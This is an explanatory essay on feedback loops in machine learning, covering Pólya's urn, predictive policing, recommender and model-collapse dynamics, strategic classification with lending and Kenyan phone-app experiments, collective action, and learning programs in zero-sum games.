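If the first ball is red, the urn then has two reds and one blue, so the chance of another red is ⅔. The probability of drawing two reds is therefore ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, and the same is true of two blues. The remaining ⅓ is the probability of drawing one of each, in either order. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls.

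The same holds after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has the probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!,

whatever the order of the colours, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), which does not depend on k. In the long run the share of red balls settles, and every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept that a process can settle on a random limit. Economists call it lock-in.

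This is a clear example of path dependence. The first draw moves the share of red from ½ to either ⅓ or ⅔, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can forecast the limit at the start, but someone who sees 70 per cent red after a hundred draws can be about 95 per cent sure that the limit will be within nine percentage points of 70 per cent.

### Patrols that follow the records

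*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the urn to model police patrols. A police station has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and blue for B. Every morning a program draws a ball and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds a ball of the same colour, but it receives no data from the other district.

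Suppose first that an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to either district. On average, nothing changes on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth the program carries out one step of Pólya's urn. The share of patrols therefore settles at a random value, even though the districts are identical. If the program starts with records of 200 crimes from A and one from B, A's expected share stays at 200/201, so on average the loop neither enlarges nor corrects the initial imbalance.

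Now suppose that drawing a red ball, for district A, leads to a new record 10 per cent of the time, and drawing a blue one, for district B, 11 per cent of the time. The program is still equally likely to draw any of the balls, so the two sets of records grow like savings accounts with different rates of compound interest, and the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent. They argue that each district's share of patrols should match its share of crime, which would give B only 52 per cent.

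The theorem does not give the time this takes, which can be very long. If we ignore chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1. If each starts with ten records, B gets two-thirds of the patrols only when A has about 10,000 records and B about 20,000. At roughly one new record every ten days, that would take nearly 800 years. When the difference in crime is this small, early luck affects the allocation of patrols much more than the difference does.

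The runaway is much faster if the districts differ more and the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn using data for Oakland, where the two districts with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The urn started with 609 balls for the busier district and 379 for the other, and each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols moved towards 100 per cent. It should have been 56.7 per cent, the district's share of the drug incidents.

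When crime rates differ between districts, the long-run allocation of patrols is easy to forecast if one knows the rates, but a small change in them can reverse it. If the chance of finding a crime in A rose from 10 to 12 per cent, the long-run allocation would switch from every patrol in B to every patrol in A. Early luck can also keep the wrong district ahead for a long time before the allocation settles.

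Sending every patrol to B is also performatively stable, because the program then gets no evidence against doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

### Correcting for where the officers went

If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A and 10 per cent in B, and crime is equally common in both, they will record nine crimes in A for every one in B. This imbalance comes entirely from the patrols, and the department can correct for it because it knows where it sent its officers. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each record from A with a probability of 10 per cent and each record from B with a probability of 90 per cent.

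In general, let x be A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and B. On a given day the program adds a ball for A with probability

x × a × (1 − x),

because the officer must go to A, find a crime there, and have the record survive the filter. For B the probability is (1 − x) × b × x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so the ratio of new records is a to b, whatever the present allocation. The urn therefore converges to the right shares. Survey statisticians use a similar correction when they give more weight to answers from people whom they were unlikely to contact.

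The correction adjusts the data without changing the forecasting program. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm, using a memory of 180 days and 300 simulated one-year runs. The allocations were still noisy with the filter, but they fluctuated around the right shares instead of varying wildly from run to run. The filter requires some patrols everywhere, because if the officer never visits A, there are no records from A to reweight.

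Residents also report crimes, and their calls do not depend on where the officer is. In the urn model, giving equal weight to reported and discovered crimes keeps one district from eventually getting all the patrols. With the Oakland rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district 59.9 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7. In a comparison with a randomly chosen third district, it gets 65.9 per cent instead of 61.0.

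That error is modest, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which may not be true. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used surveys of how often victims in each district report crimes. The programs predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, regardless of how much crime there was. Correcting for patrols does not correct for these differences in reporting.

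### A trial in Los Angeles

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, sending them to an area lowers the number of crimes there, and the feedback becomes damping. Whether deterrence outweighs the increase in detected crime probably depends on the type of crime. Victims usually notice a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so extra patrols can prevent burglaries without uncovering many more. Drug possession, however, mostly enters the records when an officer looks for it.

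The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's algorithm on crimes that victims report. The algorithm used the times and places of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. In a randomised trial from November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three divisions received daily maps with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled the boxes when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst chose each day's boxes, and the officers did not know which.

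Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found that the proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm picked the boxes and the other days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

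Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the trial much better evidence of the algorithm's immediate effect on arrests than a simulation would be. The trial is weaker evidence about the feedback loop because, as Semsar and colleagues point out, it did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use. A slow build-up would also have been hard to see, because the algorithm and the analysts worked from the history of the same divisions, and any distortion in that history could have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial does not show whether arrests were fair to begin with. They also warn that results might be worse for discretionary crimes or for a program that learns from arrests, which is close to the case that Lum and Isaac simulated.

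Human analysts also rely on old records, so replacing the algorithm with people would not necessarily break the feedback loop. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to send officers where past crime was high. Both methods developed a bias through feedback. Predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the less fair of the two in a longer run. In some versions of the simulation, patrols drifted towards excess in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records.

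Hotspots can form even when crimes are scattered at random. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Chapman and colleagues gave PredPol's algorithm randomly scattered artificial crimes and sent simulated patrols to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 days, but none formed when the feedback was removed. Semsar and colleagues question whether the algorithm caused the hotspots, since any rule that polices only ten areas would favour those ten. Still, the comparison shows the path dependence of the urn in a program closer to those police departments have used.

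### Recommendations

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a recommender system can improve its predictions. It can learn what viewers already like, or it can steer them towards things that are easier to predict. If the system learns mostly from what people watch after it has shown them something, its records of successful recommendations do not show which of these it has done.

The policing urn gives a rough idea of how strong this loop might be. Suppose that 60 per cent of viewers who are recommended film A finish it, against 50 per cent for film B, and that the platform recommends each film in proportion to its recorded completions. If all the recorded completions come from recommendations, A eventually gets every recommendation. Its share would be 54.5 per cent if recommendations were proportional to the completion rates.

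People also find films through friends, reviews and searches, and these viewings play the same role as residents' calls to the police. The formula for reported crimes gives these long-run shares:

| Weight of viewings from outside recommendations | A's share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 56.8% |
| All | 54.5% |

Even a weight of one tenth keeps the less popular film in circulation. The loop is therefore weaker than the pure urn model suggests when people have other ways to find things, and strongest on a service that people use without ever searching. These figures assume that the outside viewings reflect the films' appeal. If viewers choose a film because friends saw it recommended, the platform still influences those viewings indirectly.

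Suggestions can also distort the data that a different model uses. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from the number of people searching for flu-related terms, and it overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

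Language models produce text on a much larger scale, and some of it may end up in the training data of later models. Model collapse is the hypothesis that repeated training on such text causes models to degenerate. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among the main sources for this claim, and describes one form of the damage as a loss of "distributional support", meaning that some things found in the real data no longer appear at all.

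The mechanism is easiest to see in a model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose people's heights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 100. The first model takes its mean and variance from a sample of 100 people. The second takes them from 100 artificial heights drawn from the first model's bell curve, and so on, so only the first model uses real measurements.

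Each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the curve it came from. The average squared distance of the sampled heights from the old mean equals, on average, the old variance. But the new model's variance is calculated from the sample's own mean, the point that makes the average squared distance smallest, so it is lower by the square of the distance between the two means. With samples of n heights, this loss averages 1/n of the old variance. With n = 100, each generation keeps on average 99 per cent of the previous generation's variance, which leaves about 37 per cent after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

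Statisticians usually correct this loss by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but this does not prevent the collapse. The correction makes the variance's average growth factor 1, but the variance still rises in some generations and falls in others, and a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. In a typical run, the variance shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation.

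The models predictably lose variety, but the height they converge on depends on the path each run takes. In the uncorrected version, the average loss of variance within runs equals the increase in the variance of the mean across runs. After very many generations, the models in each run produce practically one height, and across runs this height has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the same as the original population. One run may end near 163 cm and another near 178 cm.

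Something similar happens to rare words. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the original text will be missing from about 37 per cent of random samples of 100 words. If each new model only copies the frequencies in its sample, a missing word can never return, and after enough generations only one word remains. The chance that a given word is the one left equals its share of the original text. Real language models learn from far larger samples and give at least a small probability to words they have rarely seen, so they would lose variety more gradually.

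### Keeping the old data

In Pólya's urn, each colour's share settles somewhere between 0 and 1 and no colour dies out, because every ball stays in the urn. When words are copied from one generation to the next, only one word eventually remains, because each generation's sample replaces the old data. Much of the dispute about model collapse is over whether what developers do is closer to keeping old data or replacing it.

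Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), whom Hardt cites on this point, replied to the collapse claim that the error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to them. The heights show why. In the k-th generation the newest 100 heights are only 1/k of the whole collection, so they move its mean only 1/k as far as they would by themselves. The loss of variance is the square of that movement, so it is 1/k² as large. The losses are then roughly

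1% × (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + ¹⁄₁₆ + …),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However many generations follow, on average more than 98 per cent of the original variance remains.

Hardt cites Bertrand and colleagues (2024) and Gerstgrasser and colleagues for the result that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise such loops. If 10 of each generation's 100 heights come from newly measured people and 90 from the previous model, the variance settles at about 95 per cent of the original. The three policies compare as follows.

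| Average variance left, as a share of the original | Generation 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model sees only the previous model's output | 99.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| Each model sees all real and generated data so far | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Each model sees 10% new real data, 90% output of the previous model | 99.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The claim and the reply are compatible because they assume different training data. A web archive keeps its older pages when new ones appear, so complete replacement looks like an extreme case. But a developer who relies on fresh human text must find it, and that becomes harder as generated text spreads.

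By July 2026 Hardt was offering explanations for why training on generated text stays stable. He extends his stable-signal analysis to language models that repeatedly train on mixtures of real and generated data. In the simplest version, a tenth of the training text is real and the rest comes from the previous model. Ignoring sampling error, word frequencies behave like the video platform's predictions in the previous section, so an error in the first model shrinks by a tenth every generation.

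Hardt also finds that keeping past generated data can greatly slow convergence. If a tenth of the text is still real and the rest comes in equal parts from all earlier models, an error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of generations raised to the power −0.1. An error present at generation 10 then takes until about generation 10,000 to halve. If the generated text came only from the last model, an error would halve in about seven generations. Keeping old data protects variety, but an archive full of old output also preserves the mistakes of early models, so lock-in, as in Pólya's urn, becomes a greater danger than collapse.

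### Text from other developers' models

A developer's training data may also include text from competitors' models, in which case no developer controls the whole loop. (A later section discusses how errors can also pass along a chain of agents without any retraining.) The same arithmetic gives a first idea of the effect. Suppose that two developers each train on 10 per cent real text, 60 per cent output from their own last model and 30 per cent output from the other's. At first, developer A's model uses some phrase ten more times per million words than people do, while B's uses it as often as people do.

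| Generation | A's excess | B's excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Each generation, the difference between the two models shrinks to 30 per cent of its previous size, but their average excess shrinks only to 90 per cent. The models become alike within a few generations, long before either matches human writing, and B acquires a habit that its own data never contained. Someone who compared the two models at generation 3 and found them similar might wrongly conclude that both matched human writing.

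Both excesses still go to zero, because each developer uses some real text. If neither did, the average excess would not shrink, and the pair would settle on a shared frequency that depended on their starting frequencies. In practice, developers also select and filter their training text. This could weaken such habits, or strengthen them if the filter is a model with the same habits.

None of these loops is chaotic. When models copy text, a small difference between two starting models shrinks or at worst persists, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow. In the urn models, the uncertainty comes from random draws and from which district or film is slightly ahead. A forecaster who knew the rule and had seen the first few hundred steps could predict most of these cases fairly well.

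## People who adapt to the rule that judges them

Drivers who follow a navigation app change its data without meaning to, but loan applicants may change a lender's data deliberately, because the lender's model decides whether they get the money. Strategic adaptation means changing one's behaviour or recorded features to get a better decision from a model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a rule that accepts or refuses each person. Then each person finds the easiest change to their features that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The institution wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything.

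### A lender with a cutoff

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. Everyone who starts at 60 or above will repay, everyone below will default, and the lender approves scores of at least 60. A loan is worth $300 to an applicant. Raising a score by one point costs $30, perhaps in fees for credit cards the applicant doesn't need, and has no effect on whether the applicant repays. Ten points would cost the full $300, so only applicants who are less than ten points short will buy the points they need. Everyone who starts between 50 and 60 therefore moves to exactly 60, and the lender approves these applicants, a tenth of the total, even though they will default.

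A lender that anticipates this can set the cutoff at 70. Then only people who start above 60 find it worthwhile to move, and the lender again approves the right applicants. But those who start between 60 and 70 now pay an average of $150 each to reach the cutoff, even though they were already applicants the lender should approve.

Retraining leads to a different cutoff. At 60, nearly all the applicants with a score of exactly 60 default, so a lender trying to minimize wrong decisions raises the cutoff to 61. Applicants respond, and most of those now at 61 default too. The cutoff keeps rising until it reaches 65, where the applicants at the cutoff started between 55 and 65 and half of them repay. With a cutoff above 65, most applicants at the cutoff repay, so the lender sees no reason in the latest data to refuse them. Any cutoff from 65 to 70 is stable in this sense, but only 70 avoids all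 errors. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that for a broad class of costs, the stable cutoffs likewise form a range with the institution's best cutoff at the top.

### Who pays for the lender's accuracy

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would actually do so. They prove that raising the cutoff never lowers this burden. When people adapt, switching to a more accurate cutoff than the one the institution would use if nobody adapted always increases the burden.

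The burden may also fall unequally. If a second group of applicants has the same scores but pays $60 a point, its members will move less than five points.

| Cutoff | Wrongly approved (starting score) | Wrongly refused (starting score) | Burden, first group | Burden, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | First group, 50–60; second group, 55–60 | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| 65 | First group, 55–60 | Nobody | $9.38 | $18.75 |
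| 70 | Nobody | Second group, 60–65 | $37.50 | $75.00 |

If the groups are the same size, the lender makes the wrong decision on 2.5 per cent of applicants whether the cutoff is 65 or 70. At 65 it approves some people who will default, while at 70 it rejects some who would have repaid. The burden on both groups is four times as high at 70, but a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will still choose that cutoff.

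A group can also be at a disadvantage because its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, although a careful applicant may make them because English is their second language. They also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and the difference in burden grew as the cutoff rose. The scores are real, but the study assumes how hard it is to raise a score by a point, so it is better evidence of which group has the larger burden than of how much larger that burden is.

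### Finding a robust rule

With a single score and a known cost, the lender can work out the best cutoff by hand. With many features, the difficulty depends on how the costs are structured. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible rule if each set of features has its own cost, however a person arrived at it. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to work in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method always finds one.

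These results describe the worst case. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for a spammer. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little.

### Gaming and improvement

The extra points in the lender's example did not make anyone more likely to repay. But an applicant might raise a score by paying off debts, which could make default less likely. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) separate the two cases by their effect on the true outcome. A rule incentivises improvement if the average outcome is better after people respond to it, and gaming otherwise.

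Their main example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule makes applicants more skilled. If better programmers just tend to contribute more, the rule produces more contributions but no more skill. Past records may look the same, because skill and contributions are correlated in both cases.

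If contributing builds skill, contributions can remain a good predictor after everyone starts making them. If it doesn't, they become a weaker predictor, and the model gives them less weight once the company retrains it.

Miller and colleagues show that a rule can lead people to improve even if it uses features that do not cause the outcome. A test score does not cause knowledge, for example, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based on it gets people to study. The designer therefore needs to know both what causes the outcome and how much effort each change takes.

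Miller and colleagues prove that any method that reliably finds rules that incentivise improvement must also solve a causal problem. Suppose a method always finds such a rule or correctly reports that none exists. We can give it a problem in which skill is the target and people can change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, the method finds a rule. If skill causes contributions, it reports that there is none. Either answer reveals the direction of causation, and repeating the test for every linked pair of features reveals the whole causal diagram. Records alone generally cannot settle these directions.

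The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues also say they have not shown that good incentives are impossible, or even especially hard to compute. The software company could pay some randomly chosen programmers to contribute and later test whether their skills had improved more than those of other programmers.

### Who moves first

In the lender's example the institution moves first and applicants respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers are the ones who move first, and they do best by anticipating how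 the filter will change in response to their emails.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one side updates much faster than the other and both learn reasonably well. The faster side can reach its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side can plan around that response. A company that retrains very often therefore lets the people it judges move first.

This can benefit both sides. In one of their examples, a model predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight θ. The feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the best weight is 1 when nobody games the model. Everyone wants a high prediction and can raise their feature by up to 2.

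If the institution leads, people add the full 2 to their feature. Knowing this, the institution sets θ at 0.2, and each person gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people lead, they know that adding μ will cause the institution to set θ at 1/(1 + μ²), so their gain is

μ/(1 + μ²),

which is largest when μ is 1. They therefore hold back and add only 1, the institution sets θ at 0.5, and each person gains 0.5. The institution's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, also falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

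The example relies on a model with no constant term. If the model had one, the institution could subtract the shift from every prediction, and the order of play would not matter. Zrnic and colleagues also study a logistic regression model in which only people with the unfavourable outcome change their features. They find that both sides do at least as well when people lead as when the institution leads. In simulations, the advantage of people leading was clear when they could change their features a lot, and disappeared when they could change them only a little.

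The population must also act as a single player, which is a harder condition to meet. One person's data hardly affect θ, so somebody who held back alone would get a lower prediction and nothing in return. People can lead only if they coordinate, as some ride-hailing drivers do. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers logging off together so that the platform's pricing program would detect a shortage and raise fares. The drivers logged back on once fares had risen.

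If the two sides update at similar speeds, the theorem does not say who leads. (The next section discusses learners that adapt to each other in this way.)

### Gaming a phone app in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites several cases of people adapting to official rules. One study found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a welfare programme, manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

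For their own experiment, Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to build an app like those of Kenya's digital lenders. These lenders judge applicants by how they use their phones, and about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. The experiment involved 1,557 people. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead.

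In some weeks the app only recorded normal phone use, and a survey supplied each person's income and other characteristics. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. These payments measured how easily people could change each behaviour. People sent about 25 more texts a week for every extra US cent per text, but an extra cent for each person called during working hours increased the number of people they called by only 0.5.

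In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. Each was randomly assigned one of two formulas. The standard one added 0.63 cents for every outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents for every outgoing text and added 0.07 cents for every incoming text. The robust one accounted for how easily people can change their texting. It kept most of the reward for calls, reduced the penalty for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, and used evening texts instead of incoming ones. Only some participants saw their formula. Björkegren and colleagues ran similar challenges for intelligence, measured by a puzzle test, and for overall phone activity.

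| Typical error in the payment | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula hidden | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income, formula shown | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| All three targets, formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| All three targets, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Across all three targets, showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23 per cent. Replacing a hidden standard formula with a published robust one increased the error by only 8 per cent. That is a fairly small increase in exchange for transparency, which lenders often oppose by arguing that publishing a formula would ruin it.

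This experiment is better evidence than a simulated lender because real people responded to real money. But the final stage was small, with between 74 and 91 weekly observations for each version of the income challenge. The income formula was also a poor predictor even before people gamed it, because its three features of phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income. The experiment therefore shows more about how gaming distorts a formula than about whether a useful formula would still work when people game it.

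Björkegren and colleagues also used a simulation to compare their robust rule with retraining, which they call the industry approach. Retraining eventually worked, but the losses in the first rounds would have ruined a lender. Gaming raised the standard rule's loss from 0.27 to 3,961. The loss was still 626 after one retraining, then fell to 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three. After a thousand, it was within about 1 per cent of the robust rule's 1.94.

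### When people don't know the rule

If nobody had gamed the robust rule in that simulation, its loss would have been 9.2, far worse than the standard rule's 0.27. A rule designed for people who adapt can therefore do badly when they don't. Most of the theory assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds in the best possible way. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) says that people seldom have full information about the rule, and that researchers have not settled on a standard way to model what they do know.

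When the income formula was hidden, the Kenyan participants who tried to look rich seem to have guessed it badly. They made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, although the formula rewarded calls and penalised texts. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. The standard errors are about as large as these effects or larger, so all four may be partly or wholly chance, and they aren't evidence that people respond precisely.

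In the lender's example, the best cutoff depends on how many applicants know the rule. Suppose only some of the applicants who pay $30 a point know it, and the rest leave their scores alone. A cutoff of 60 wrongly approves the informed applicants who start between 50 and 60, and a cutoff of 70 wrongly refuses the uninformed ones who start between 60 and 70. The cutoff that gives fewer errors is 60 when fewer than half are informed and jumps to 70 when more than half are, a small example of a threshold effect.

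That share probably grows with time. Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a rule secret is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest raising the cutoff gradually, since an institution can hardly predict how fast such knowledge will spread.

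Slow learning also makes the feedback harder to measure. The convergence theorem for retraining depends on how much the data change when the model changes. In the simulation, the lender's applicants responded at once. If real applicants take a year to work out a new rule, a lender that checks after a month will find a weak response and may wrongly conclude that its retraining will converge.

### Acting together

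A group of users can change the model itself if enough of them alter their data in the same way. Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic proposed a general way to model this in 2023, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. A fraction of the population agrees on a strategy for changing its data, the firm trains on everyone's data, and the group succeeds to the extent that the trained model does what the group wanted.

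How large the group must be depends on how much other data it has to outweigh. Imagine a music service with a million playlists that recommends, after each song, whichever song most often comes next in them. Fans of a little-known singer want the service to recommend her. If the usual successor to a hit follows it in 20,000 playlists, they need 20,001 members to displace it. But if they choose an obscure song whose usual successor follows it in only 40 playlists, 41 members are enough, or about 0.004 per cent of the playlists. In general, a group that makes up a share α of the playlists succeeds if

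α > (1 − α)q,

where q is the share of other people's playlists that contain the rival pairing. The drawback is that few people play the obscure song, so the fans would need to repeat the trick with many such songs to gain a large audience.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a strategy of this kind, in which users edit their playlists to steer a recommender. Editing a single playlist has little effect, but participants need very little technical skill. Organisers can collect the data they need from public pages with a program, a method called web scraping. The work leaves the creation of an app to coordinate participants to future research.

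In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), members of a collective pool their data to learn which strategy will work. One result implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, probably because a collective that makes up the same share of a larger platform has more members and so more data to learn from.

Keeping a group together can be harder than fooling the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to free-riding, where people enjoy the benefits of a joint effort without contributing to it. A driver who stays online while the others log off earns the higher fare and loses no working time. A group's success also depends on the learning algorithm it is trying to influence, which its members may not know.

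*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) finds that when two or more groups try to influence the same system, their relative size matters a great deal. In the playlist example, if 60 fans of one singer and 50 fans of another choose the same obscure song, the service recommends only the first singer. Eleven more fans of the second singer would reverse the result. A real recommender uses more than one count, so it would probably respond less abruptly.

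## Learning systems that adapt to one another and never settle

If applicants change their records faster than a lender retrains, the lender can anticipate their response. But when both sides learn at a similar speed, each adapts to behavior the other has already changed. A learning rule that reliably finds the best choice against a fixed opponent can then lead both sides away from equilibrium.

### Two programs and a penalty kick

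Suppose two programs play penalty kicks against each other in a video game. The kicker shoots left or right, and the keeper dives left or right. The keeper gains a point for choosing the same side as the kicker and loses a point otherwise, and the kicker's points are the opposite. A game like this, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, is called zero-sum.

Let x be the share of shots that go left minus the share that go right, so x = 0.2 means 60 per cent left and 40 per cent right. Let y be the same for the keeper's dives. The keeper's average score is then xy, and the kicker's is −xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both programs choose left or right at random with equal probability.

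After each round of kicks, both programs move a small step in the direction that would have improved their own score. With a learning rate of η, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Either rule works well against an opponent that doesn't learn. If the keeper always favours the left by the same amount, x falls by an equal step each round until every shot goes right, which is the kicker's best response. But when both programs learn, squaring the two new values and adding them gives

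x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the terms in xy cancel. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) each round. With η = 0.1 that is about half a per cent, so the distance doubles roughly every 139 rounds. The programs also circle the equilibrium, about once every 63 rounds.

| Round | Kicker's lean, x | Keeper's lean, y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
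| 0 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 16 | −0.003 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 32 | −0.117 | −0.006 | 0.117 |
| 47 | −0.004 | −0.126 | 0.126 |
| 63 | 0.137 | −0.001 | 0.137 |

At first the kicker favours the left, so the keeper learns to dive left. By round 16 the kicker has no preference, but the keeper's preference for the left is at its strongest, so the kicker starts to favour the right. The keeper then has to unlearn diving left and learn to dive right. By the time it has, the kicker is already shifting back towards the left.

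Both x and y must stay between −1 and 1. The programs reach the edge of this range after about 470 rounds. From then on, they swing between almost always choosing left and almost always choosing right, whether shooting or diving.

A smaller learning rate only slows this down. The road-time estimate at the start settled at any rate between 0 and 2, but here no positive rate works. With η = 0.01 the distance takes nearly 14,000 rounds to double, and even with infinitely small steps the programs would go round in a circle without getting any closer. (In some games larger steps cause chaos, the subject of the next section.)

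### Average behaviour and daily behaviour

Over the first 63 rounds, x averages −0.0001 and y averages −0.006, although both swung by more than 0.1 in each direction. Someone who saw only the totals would think both programs had been making their choices by fair coin toss.

This happens in zero-sum games whenever both sides use no-regret algorithms, whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average leans over all rounds so far, and s for the keeper's average score. By always shooting to the side the keeper used less, the kicker could have scored |ȳ| per kick, while it actually scored −s. The keeper could have scored |x̄| and actually scored s. So

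kicker's regret per round = |ȳ| + s,
keeper's regret per round = |x̄| − s.

The two regrets add up to |x̄| + |ȳ|, so if both shrink to zero, both averages must approach the equilibrium, however erratic the individual rounds are. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that guarantees about averages can hold while play diverges, repeats itself or is chaotic. It also cites a result that, in almost all games, no rule in a broad family of no-regret rules can settle on an equilibrium in which any player randomises. The family includes multiplicative weights, which multiplies the weight of each option by a factor that depends on how well the option just did.

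Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees less, even about average play. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, explain that the long-run frequencies of no-regret play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which nobody would gain by switching to a single fixed choice. This is a weak requirement. They note that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed that learners can do better than every fixed choice while using only options that, whatever the others do, are strictly worse than some alternative. A learner can do this by switching between several bad options at the right moments, because regret is measured only against fixed choices.

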